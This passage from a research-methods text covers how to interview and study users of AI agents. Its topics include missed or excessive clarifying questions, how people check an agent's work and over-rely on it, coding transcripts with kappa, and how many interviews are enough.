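Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) tried something close to the marked list in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*. Their system, SpotMe, watches and listens while a person explores a dashboard of data on fatal police use of force. It then stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly. It doesn't carry out a task for the user, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. Sixteen participants worked with SpotMe and then went through a record of its decisions, including some to stay silent.

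Before seeing the record, three people thought SpotMe was silent because of a delay or because it was waiting for them to ask. After seeing it, they described staying silent as a decision. Five participants disagreed with a decision or with part of the reason given for it. One of them, P3, accepted one silence but responded to another with "Don't stay silent next time". People can therefore judge individual moments when a system did nothing.

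SpotMe's record included the system's reasons, which could change people's minds. P11 had wanted confirmation after completing a step but, after reading why SpotMe hadn't provided it, decided that not being "spoon fed" was a good thing in retrospect. P11 may have been right, but an interviewer who wants to know what users felt was missing during the session needs them to mark the list before they read the agent's reasons. The list should therefore leave those reasons out. The interviewer can reveal them afterwards and record any change separately.

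The main practical difficulty is time, because the few minutes a participant spends filling in a rating scale may not be enough for researchers to find 14 choices in a long log. If every participant sees the same recorded run, researchers can prepare the list in advance. With a live agent, a language model could draft the list for a researcher to check. Researchers could instead include only kinds of choices they had picked beforehand, such as those involving money, location and anything hard to reverse, since a shorter list made by a fixed rule is better than a long one made in a hurry.

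### When the agent asks too much

An agent can also ask too often, and an interview that covers only missing questions will push designers toward agents that do. In the *Collaborative Gym* session on birth rates, the agent asked the user what to focus on, then which demographic factors or time frames. The user answered with factors only, so the agent asked about the time frame again. It later asked how to handle non-numeric values that were causing errors, and later still which birth outcomes mattered. A user could easily have found the question about non-numeric values useful and still have wished that the agent had asked the others in one message.

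To bring out this difference, the interviewer can list the questions the agent asked and have the user mark each one "worth asking", "should have decided itself" or "I had already told it". Asking "Did it ask too many questions?" would hide the difference. The mark "I had already told it" also reveals one-way information flow, because the agent had the answer and didn't use it. For each question that was worth asking, the interviewer can add, "Did it come at a good time?"

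People's tolerance for questions varies. At the end of the SpotMe sessions, seven of the 16 participants chose to let the system help without asking, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent until they requested help, and three said it depended on the situation. P7 expected that answering SpotMe each time would become "tedious and annoying" and preferred to ignore any help that wasn't needed. P10 wanted to be asked so that they could explore alone first. Participants made these choices after about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer, and Khan and colleagues do not treat them as lasting preferences.

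Users can easily ignore unwanted help when a system only offers comments, but this is harder when an agent has already paid for a room. P7 might therefore well want an agent that spends money to ask more questions.

An agent's questions can also make users feel less in control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative work with AI, asked people to respond to the statement that clarifying questions had reduced their sense of agency, which it defines as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. This possibility is useful to raise because the chatbot user who felt "pushed" was constantly asked for input. An interviewer could ask more openly, "What effect, if any, did its questions have on how much you were in charge?"

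### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Usage data can show how often an agent asks users for input in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent.

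The reasons an agent stops matter more to an interviewer than how often it stops. A language model sorted Claude Code's stops by reason. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, and to get approval before acting in 11 percent, for a total of 59 percent. Another 21 percent of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12 percent were to request missing credentials or access. These last two kinds give the agent something it lacks, but they don't necessarily give the user a say. An agent could ask for a password ten times and never ask which hotel the user wants, so researchers should count them separately from stops to offer a choice, clarify a request or get approval.

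Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and researchers can't tell from the figures whether it does. If an agent asks twice as often on hard tasks, but those tasks contain four times as many choices that users care about, it misses more of them than on easy tasks. To find out, researchers would need users to mark the choices the agent made without asking.

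Interviewers can start with the interruptions. In 32 percent of them, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the agent might have avoided some of these by asking first. An interviewer can play the recording from just before the user stepped in and ask, "Should it have checked with you here, or was it reasonable to carry on?" This covers only the choices that users caught while the agent was working, so it would miss the non-refundable room in Lisbon, which would have caused no interruption.

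## Questions about over-reliance

If an interviewer had asked the Lisbon traveller "Did you rely on the agent too much?", the traveller would have said no, because they didn't know that the room was non-refundable. The question can even identify the wrong users as over-reliant. Someone who spots a wrong hotel date just before paying may say, "Yes, I nearly trusted it," while someone who over-relies on the agent and pays without noticing the date will say that everything went well.

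Interviewers learn more by asking how the user checked the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how people checked a coding agent's work and compared those checks with the errors in it. They first interviewed people about everyday use, then ran an experiment.

### Twelve accounts of checking less

The first set of interviews was with 12 regular users of generative AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. Over about half an hour, the interviewer asked how they normally checked AI output and whether they could recall accepting any without evaluating it closely.

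Some had done so on purpose. F3 knew it was a bad habit and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. F8 would not use AI output directly in high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. F1 examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Others noticed the lapse only later, or suspected that they sometimes missed it. When busy, F12 said, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". F6 noticed after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

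F6 could describe this lapse only because the article turned out to be fake. Interviews like these therefore show that people skip checks, and what it feels like to find out, but not how often they do so.

The interviewer also read participants a description of people who do "relatively little checking" and asked whether it resonated. This makes the habit easier to admit, but it also suggests the answer. In another question, the interviewer asked how they would tell intentional delegation from an unintentional failure to evaluate, which requires participants to do the researcher's analysis. In a post-interaction interview, the researcher can ask about one step the participant didn't check and judge from the answer whether they delegated it intentionally.

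### An experiment with silent defects

In the experiment, 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that adds up a gym member's bill. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, a deliberately planted fault that broke a requirement without causing the code to fail the automatic checks. In the last two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

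Participants had to pass the automatic checks before handing in each function. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is people's own view of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were that the code met every requirement.
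- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running a test.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the seeded fault.

An interview mainly provides evidence of perceived oversight, and a log provides evidence of behavioural oversight. To measure effective oversight, researchers need to know what the errors are.

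Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Confidence also varied little with task difficulty. It averaged 4.08 in the hardest task, where only one of 12 people fixed the defect, and 4.50 in the easiest, where nine of 12 did.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same when 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true at that point. The programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. An interviewer who asks "How sure were you that it was right?" therefore learns very little about whether the user missed something.

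Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But the longer time presumably includes repairing the code, so it doesn't show that they spent twice as long checking.

Participants also rated their checking as more thorough for the defects they fixed (4.14 on average) than for the others (3.49). These ratings are mainly useful for comparing one person's answers with each other. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably check more than those who gave themselves low ones. But the 16 people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. Since they gave the ratings afterwards, finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

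An interviewer can still use such ratings to choose what to ask about. For example, they could ask, "You rated your checking lower here than on the other two tasks. What did you do differently?" This is better than asking why someone gave a 3, because it compares the participant's own ratings across tasks.

Participants who often delegated work to AI were no better at finding the defects than those who rarely did. Skill in Python mattered more. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. A user's daily use of AI tools is therefore a poor reason for an interviewer to skip the questions about checking.

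### Where the checking stopped

The billing task shows how someone can check an agent's work and still miss an error. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it would not reveal the error either, because the code handled those correctly. A participant who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would see the error, because the code would return 50 instead of zero.

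Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. The table gives their count and an interview question for each stage. Each count is a subset of the one above it.

| How far the participant got | Tasks | Interview question |
|---|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 | What did you check? |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | What did you think might be wrong? |
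| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | What result would have shown you that it was wrong? |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | What did that result tell you? |
| Fixed it | 26 | How did you know that the fix had worked? |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28.

Participants most often missed the defect because their checks were too general. In 23 tasks, they did things like rerun an existing example or tell the agent to "check" its work. In another five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect. In five more, the evidence was on the screen, but they didn't see what it meant. A participant in this last group could truthfully describe a good test and would sound careful, so the interviewer needs to ask what they concluded from the result.

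Asking "Did you check it?" would not have revealed how much participants improved in this study. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. But the share of tasks with any extra check barely changed, from about 92 percent to 91 percent, so participants would have given almost the same answers in both rounds. Their checks had become better targeted, and they understood the results better.

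Some of this improvement may have come from suspicion. After seeing the first results, P42 thought there "might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly. Researchers who reveal a fault partway through should therefore analyse the later tasks separately. Participants in this study also knew their results by the final interview, so hindsight could have influenced how they described their checking.

Suspicion may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint. It is still reason enough to ask, "Had anything made you suspicious by then?", since a user may have checked one booking carefully only because the previous one went wrong.

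### Five questions about checking

An interviewer who has little time can choose five questions:

1. What did you check?
2. What result would have shown you that it was wrong?
3. What did you leave untested?
4. Can you explain this part to me?
5. What would you have done without the agent?

Two participants in the experiment show what the second and third questions can add. P29 ran the test cases and the automatic check, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". P26 noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", meaning whether the code treated labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same. P26 then tested this requirement, and the code failed.

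P26 and P29 could both have answered the first question with "I tested it". If the interviewer had asked what result would have shown an error, P29 could probably have named only a failed test, while P26 could have said that an error would leave the two labels separate. P26 also knew what the supplied example didn't test, whereas P29 took two passing results as proof that the whole solution worked.

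Others had the agent do part of the checking. P33 copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle unusual cases, and P27 had it write tests, which P27 then ran. This can be sensible, but the interviewer should ask what the tests covered, because a user who doesn't know can't tell what a pass means.

Suppose an agent has booked a trip and the user says, "I checked the hotel". The interviewer can ask what would have shown that the booking was wrong. If the user answers, "Dates that didn't match the flights", they have described a check that could have caught an error in the dates but not a missing refund. An answer like "I'd have seen it if something was off" doesn't name anything the user looked for, so it doesn't describe a check.

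A participant may also invent a good test on the spot. To guard against this, the interviewer should ask the first question before the second and compare both answers with the log. If a participant says a wrong date would have revealed the error but never opened a page with dates, they have described a test they could have done but didn't. Participants also learn how to check from the second question, so in a study with several tasks, the interviewer should ask it only after the last one.

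### Asking for an explanation

"Can you explain this part to me?" is a useful question because the interviewer can judge the answer. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a written version of it in *(Im)Paired Programming*, a study in which 54 students built a small web game. Half used a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

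Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. The questions covered which elements the code contained, what a given snippet was for, and how the website would behave if someone changed the snippet in a certain way. The students who used the agent had done the task more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions about elements and purpose. They were not clearly worse on the questions about changes. An interviewer should therefore ask what a part is for as well as what would happen if it changed.

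Users of the agent also rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot users did. These ratings agree in direction with the measurement, unlike users' confidence in a solution with a silent defect. A likely reason is that people can tell when they can't follow a piece of code but see no sign of a silent defect.

An earlier study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), had 52 developers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which was not an agent. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check an agent's work.

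The AI group also rated its learning lower, and one participant wrote of having "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But participants gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. An interviewer should therefore ask "How well do you understand this plan?" before asking the user to explain it, because trying to explain can change the user's answer.

The skill study lasted about an hour and tested one library, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use. Balepur and colleagues raise the same concern about an agent, but they measured whether students understood their own code, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. Their students were also working for course credit on a task they hadn't chosen.

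Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings suggest that "What did you ask the AI about the code afterwards?" is a good follow-up question for users who had an AI write their code. Four people had the AI write everything and pasted it in, and they averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also had the AI write the code but then asked it questions about it, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are far too small to prove that the questions made the difference. Still, the follow-up would have distinguished the two groups, even though all six people would have given the same answer to "Who wrote the code?"

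For a trip, the interviewer can point to the room and ask, "What happens if you have to cancel this?" A user who doesn't know that the room is non-refundable will guess or say they don't know. A good explanation is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a participant may work it out during the interview. Someone can also compare every date carefully and still not understand the fare rules. The explanation shows what the user understands, but the interviewer still needs the first three questions to find out what they checked.

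### Asking what the user would have done alone

The fifth question separates users who could have judged the work from those who couldn't. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance on an AI tool by comparing what people did with how they would have worked without it. Its follow-up interviews covered six people, including two from a group that relied heavily on the tool and remembered little of what they had built. In four of this group's seven survey responses, the person reported knowing how to do the task alone but using the tool out of habit or to save time.

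In the interviews, users from this group gave two explanations for their wrong answers about the result. Sometimes they hadn't known that the tool had added certain features, and sometimes they had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what they got. Neither explanation is evidence of a lack of skill. These users might have needed a list of what the tool had added, while someone who couldn't have done the task at all might have needed an explanation or a second opinion.

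The question can also reveal checks that people make in passing when they do the work themselves. A traveller who books a room by hand usually has to click through a page with the cancellation terms. When an agent makes the booking, the traveller may never see that page. Asking "What would you have looked at if you had booked it yourself?" can remind the traveller of the terms without the interviewer mentioning them.

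Interviewers should ask about steps rather than time saved, which people estimate poorly. In a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

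That estimate of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data with a method suited to such a small group of developers and got a range from 0.2 percent faster to 41.6 percent slower. The range just includes no effect. But even 0.2 percent faster is far from a 20 percent time saving, so the evidence that developers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

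The result is also out of date as a description of AI tools. In a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers from the first study and by 4 percent for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because of this. Some also found it hard to report their time because they did other work while an agent ran. METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

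The 2025 trial is therefore not good evidence that current agents slow people down, but it still shows that experienced people can misjudge whether they saved time, even after doing the work. The follow-up doesn't show whether developers have become better judges. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and it warned that such answers may not match reality. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that even on simple tasks, people expected to need 43 seconds with AI but needed 86.

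### When light checking is reasonable

Leaving something unchecked is not necessarily over-reliance. P24, in the experiment with silent defects, said they would have checked a serious task more, but these tasks "felt low stakes". The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed likewise aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. If people checked everything an agent did, they would lose much of the benefit of using one.

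Lijo gives a simple model of when a check is worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes it takes to fix an error after finding it, and *c* the minutes that a missed error costs later. Let *q* be the chance that the work contains an error. The first minute of checking finds an error with a chance of about *q*/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

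*q* > κ / (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, but loses the user 600 minutes if missed. The threshold error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent, so the user should check unless the agent is almost always right. If the error is instead a badly placed hotel room with free cancellation, and rebooking would take 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 5/20, or 25 percent. The same person could sensibly study the terms of a non-refundable room and barely glance at a refundable one.

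The model assumes that at most one error matters and that the user knows how often the agent is wrong, but most users have only a rough impression of this. F1 stopped checking after the system had done well for a while, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of a low error rate. After ten carefully checked results without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. By the same calculation, a user would need 11 error-free results to justify not checking the refundable room, and 352 to justify not checking when a missed error would lose the user 600 minutes.

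An interviewer can tell reasonable delegation from over-reliance by asking about three things:

- **Stakes:** "What would have happened if this had been wrong?"
- **Reversibility:** "When would you have found out, and could you still have changed it?"
- **A stated reason:** "Why did you leave that part unchecked?"

Suppose a user says, "I didn't look at the museum's opening hours, because we could just go another day." This user knows what they left unchecked, what an error would lead to and how they would deal with it. Another user says of a non-refundable room, "It looked fine." This user mentions neither the terms nor the cost of a mistake, and may not have known there was anything to decide.

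People can also think of a good reason for not checking after the fact. An interviewer can test the reason by noting whether the user mentions the unchecked part before learning of an error in it, and whether the user's confidence fits the reason. Someone who knowingly skipped checking the refunds in the billing task should be less sure about them, unless they had grounds to trust the agent with that part. Low stakes may explain why participants in the experiment checked so little, but not why they were so often confident that the code met every requirement.

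A user's reason for not checking an agent's work can also be logical but rest on a false belief. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs written by another AI. The costs given in the instructions made a full check worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error. The true rate was 30 percent. When the instructions gave this rate, all 40 reviews included some checking and no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, 29 of 40 reviews included no checking, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers were software, so the result doesn't show how people behave. But a person who has read that an agent is "97 percent accurate" could make the same mistake, so the interviewer should ask, "How often do you think it gets this wrong, and what makes you think so?"

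Researchers can also build the comparison into the task. If the trip includes one booking that is expensive to undo and one that the user can cancel for free, researchers can use the log to see whether the user checked the first more carefully. A participant who says "I check when it matters" but spent ten seconds on each has described what they intend to do rather than what they did. The comparison only works if participants have a real stake, such as a bonus they lose if they accept a bad booking.

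## Coding the transcripts and counting what they say

Twelve 40-minute interviews produce eight hours of talk, and readers of the study will see perhaps a dozen sentences of it. To condense this material, researchers code the transcripts by marking passages and giving each a short label, or code. They then look for patterns across the codes. This process is called thematic analysis, a name that covers several methods whose users disagree about what makes an analysis good.

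A marked passage should usually include the interviewer's question as well as the answer, so that it makes sense on its own and shows whether the user raised a complaint unprompted.

### Writing the codes

A good codebook defines each code and explains when to use it. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) coded 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about research on sexual behaviour. Each code had a brief definition, a full definition, rules for when to use it and when not to, and example quotations.

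It is easy to define a code without saying when not to use it. Shome and colleagues, for example, gave only one-line definitions for the codes in their study of Operator and Manus. One code covers a "preference for manual control over mediated AI use", and another covers a user who "wants manual control rather than agent mediation". Coders can't tell which to apply, so a count of either would probably be too low.

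The same codebook mixes facts with opinions. One code is for cases where the agent used the wrong year, which a researcher can verify. Another is for cases where the user felt the agent had assumed details they hadn't given. Both are useful, but an analyst should keep them separate because a user can be wrong about what the agent assumed.

These are possible definitions for three of the failures that interviews about agents look for:

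| Code | Definition | Use it when | Do not use it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The participant wanted to stop, change or undo something and couldn't, or didn't know how | They describe a particular moment and what they wanted instead | They disliked the result but never wanted to step in |
| Missed request for input | The agent made a choice alone that the participant would have wanted to be asked about | They name the choice and say, in any words, that they wanted a say in it | They only wanted to be told, or the agent asked and ignored the answer |
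| Over-reliance | The participant accepted part of the work without the checking needed to catch its errors | They describe no check, or one that could not have revealed the errors that mattered | They found the error before accepting, or had a good reason not to check |

The third code is the hardest to apply from a transcript alone, because the coder has to know which errors were possible and how serious they would have been. "Accepted without checking" is a safer label until someone has looked at the session record.

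### A clear passage and an ambiguous one

Both of these passages are invented. In the first, a participant says:

> It put us in a hotel next to the station. I'd have liked it to ask me about that, because my mother is a light sleeper.

This is a missed request for input, because the participant names the choice and says they wanted the agent to ask. It isn't loss of control, because nothing suggests they tried or wanted to change the hotel during the session.

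The second passage is harder:

> Then it just went and booked the museum for Saturday. I thought, okay, I guess that's what we're doing. I didn't really look at it after that.

Three coders may give this answer three different codes, none of which applies yet under the definitions in the table. One may hear resignation and choose "loss of control", another may notice "just went and booked" and choose "missed request for input", and a third may pick out the last sentence and choose "over-reliance". The participant doesn't say they wanted to stop the booking or have a say in it, and Saturday may have suited them. They didn't look again, but the booking may have been free to cancel.

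The coder should listen to the recording, since "okay, I guess" can sound amused or defeated, and read on to see whether the interviewer followed up. If neither helps, the coder gives the passage a neutral code such as "agent acted alone". The team then adds a rule to the codebook that coders should not infer from the word "just" that a participant wanted to be asked. When the next participant says something similar, the interviewer can ask, "What would you have wanted it to do there?"

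### From codes to themes

A code labels a single observation, while a theme is an idea that several observations share. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, warn against confusing themes with topics. "Barriers to talking about stress" is a topic, because the answers under it may have only their subject in common. Braun and Clarke's example of a theme is "weight-loss activity as good for every woman", an idea that runs through the material from a study in which participants completed stories.

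"Control" is likewise a topic in a study of agents. Progress reports are another topic, and the sessions run by Shome and colleagues show how it can lead to a theme. P16, P24 and P31 wanted to see only the final output, whereas P21, P22 and P23 wanted updates along the way. A researcher who had read only the first group's transcripts might have proposed the theme "users want fewer updates", which the second group's transcripts would have contradicted. But people in both groups found the agents' logs hard to follow because the important steps were buried in dense, uniform text. The theme "important steps are hard to find in the log" fits all six participants and identifies a problem that a designer can fix.

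Researchers should look for such counter-examples. For each theme, someone, ideally not the person who proposed it, rereads the transcripts that fit it worst and considers whether the theme is wrong or needs a condition, such as "when money is at stake".

### Measuring whether two coders agree

Researchers who want to count codes need to know whether another person would have applied them the same way. To check, two coders could, for example, read the same 50 passages separately, decide whether each one describes a missed request for input, and compare their answers.

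| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 passages, or 0.84. Some of that agreement would occur even if they weren't reading. Coder A says yes to 34 percent of the passages and coder B to 30 percent. If they handed out those answers at random, they would both say yes to 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.102 of the passages and both say no to 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.462, so they would agree on 0.564 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

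kappa = (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.63

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is rough because it is based on only 50 passages. Its 95 percent confidence interval, by the usual approximation, is about 0.40 to 0.87.

Kappa matters most for rare codes, where simple agreement is misleading. Suppose both coders say yes to one passage and no to 45, and each alone says yes to two of the remaining four. They now agree on 92 percent of passages, more than before, but kappa falls to 0.29 because they agreed on only one of the five passages in which either coder saw a missed request.

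Kappa has no natural cutoff for acceptable agreement. Guest and colleagues had two people code every third interview and discussed any code that scored 0.5 or less. They revised the codebook and recoded where necessary, ending with an overall kappa of 0.82. A score obtained after revision and recoding is not comparable with one from the first round of coding, so researchers should state which they are reporting.

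The eight passages the coders disagreed on in the example are more useful than the 0.63. If coder A's five extra yeses all resemble the museum passage, the codebook lacks a rule. If they all come from the same participant, that person may have an ironic way of talking that only one coder noticed.

A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right. Two people who built the agent may both code "okay, I guess" as satisfaction. When a study compares two systems, at least one coder should therefore come from outside the development team, and someone should remove the systems' names from the passages before anyone codes them.

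### The case against agreement statistics

Braun and Clarke reject such statistics for reflexive thematic analysis, the method they developed. They sort thematic analysis into three families. In the "coding reliability" family, several people apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. The "codebook" family also uses a structured list of codes but doesn't usually treat agreement as a measure of quality. In the "reflexive" family, the researcher codes without a codebook, revises the codes while reading, and arrives at themes only at the end.

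Reflexive researchers treat coding as interpretation and their own perspective as a resource. One who has spent years studying how people give in to software might notice something in "I guess that's what we're doing" that a newcomer would miss, and the newcomer's disagreement isn't evidence against that reading. On this view, demonstrating reliability is "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" because it treats the researcher's perspective as contamination.

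A designer deciding whether to add a confirmation step needs some assurance that the complaint isn't one researcher's invention. Braun and Clarke would have the researcher state their assumptions and show how they reached the theme, so that readers can judge the reasoning. That works for a claim such as "users treat the agent's first choice as already settled", which can be judged by how well it explains the quotations. It works less well for "users described more missed requests with system A than with system B", because that comparison depends on someone having applied the same rule to every transcript.

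The choice of method should therefore depend on the research question. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* recommends agreement statistics when people who didn't help develop the codebook should be able to reproduce the coding. This applies to a team that wants to count failures across two agents, or compare this year's agent with last year's. The reflexive method is better for finding out what people mean by being in charge. Braun and Clarke themselves think codebook methods suit applied research with fixed questions and deadlines, which describes much of the work on agents.

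Many studies use a different method from the one they name. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2024) examined 31 papers from a health journal that cited their work. Only two called their method reflexive, and many reported practices that don't fit reflexive thematic analysis, such as checking agreement between coders.

Studies of agents do this too. Tang and colleagues, who tested the Human Tool system, name reflexive thematic analysis and then add "back-to-back coding to support reliability", which presumably means that two people coded the same transcripts. Their account of the method includes neither an agreement figure nor a discussion of how their own views shaped the analysis. Shome and colleagues also name the reflexive method, but their approach, though sensible, is a kind of codebook analysis. Two of them coded three interviews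 independently, met weekly to merge overlapping codes, and settled disagreements by discussion instead of calculating a statistic.

The wrong label leaves readers unsure how to judge the findings, even if the findings are right. When coders reach consensus by discussion, a junior coder may give way to a senior one. The team can address this with little effort by keeping a list of the disputed passages and what decided each.

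### Language models as coders

Language models can code a transcript in minutes, and people who compare their codes with human codes often like the results. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between human codes and a model's codes for 24 interview segments without knowing which were which. On the first 17 segments, the majority preferred the model's codes eight times and the human codes four times, and the evaluators split evenly on the other five. All four agreed on only four of these segments, and they chose the model's codes each time.

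So the model's codes were at least competitive. But the evaluators were choosing the codes they preferred, and people can prefer a well-worded code even if it goes beyond what the participant said. "Frustration at being bypassed" sounds more insightful than "agent acted alone", but the participant in the museum passage may not have been frustrated. The evaluators also split often, which makes "as good as a human coder" a vague standard, since people disagree about which human codes are good.

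Before counting codes that a model assigned, researchers can test the model as they would a new human coder. They code about 50 passages by hand, have the model code the same passages using the full codebook, including its rules for when not to use each code, and calculate kappa to measure how well the two sets of codes agree. The passages must be ones that nobody used while writing the model's instructions. The researchers should also have the model quote the words that justify each code, then search the transcript for those words, because a model can invent quotations.

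Newer work divides the labour differently. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) presents Smart Coder, a framework in which people and a language model code together. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) is about models that discuss their disagreements, much as Shome and colleagues discussed theirs. Agreement among models is weaker evidence if they are copies of one model or learned from similar text, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A kappa of 0.9 between two runs of the same model shows that the model is consistent, but checking whether it follows the codebook requires a comparison with careful human coding.

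A model is also a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. A researcher who has read all 12 knows that P4 jokes when annoyed and that P9 was in a hurry, and needs that context when a code is doubtful. One reasonable division is for people to read everything and write the codebook, then use the model as a second coder and examine the passages it codes differently.

### How many interviews are enough

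Researchers often say they stopped interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield little or nothing new. Guest and colleagues tested when this happens by analysing their interviews six at a time. The 30 interviews from Ghana produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73 percent) had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92 percent) after 12. Another 30 interviews from Nigeria added only five codes.

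Later tests gave similar results. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles and found that studies using real interviews mostly reached saturation after 9 to 17 of them, usually with participants who had a lot in common, such as the same illness. Understanding an issue takes more interviews than identifying it. In one set of 25 interviews about staying in HIV care, nine were enough to identify 91 percent of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what the issues involved. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, give similar guidelines of nine interviews to find themes and 24 to understand what they mean. In a study of agents, nine interviews might be enough to establish that users complain about not being asked, but it could take 20 or more to learn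 which choices they want to be asked about and why.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to using saturation to justify a sample size in thematic analysis. If researchers create themes by interpreting the text, another reading can always produce a new one. The 92 percent figure is also limited because it is a share of the codes found in 30 interviews, and nobody knows how many issues those women left out.

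That matters for agent failures, which may be rare. If a failure affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants meets it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure affects 10 percent of users, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.72 with 12 participants and 0.96 with 31. A study with 12 people therefore has more than a one-in-four chance of missing it, even if the interviews have become repetitive. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 29 participants.

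By the same reasoning, a failure that no participant reports may still occur among other users. If none of 12 participants reports it, the true rate could still be as high as about 22 percent, because at that rate 5 percent of 12-person samples would contain no case. With 31 participants, the upper limit is about 9 percent.

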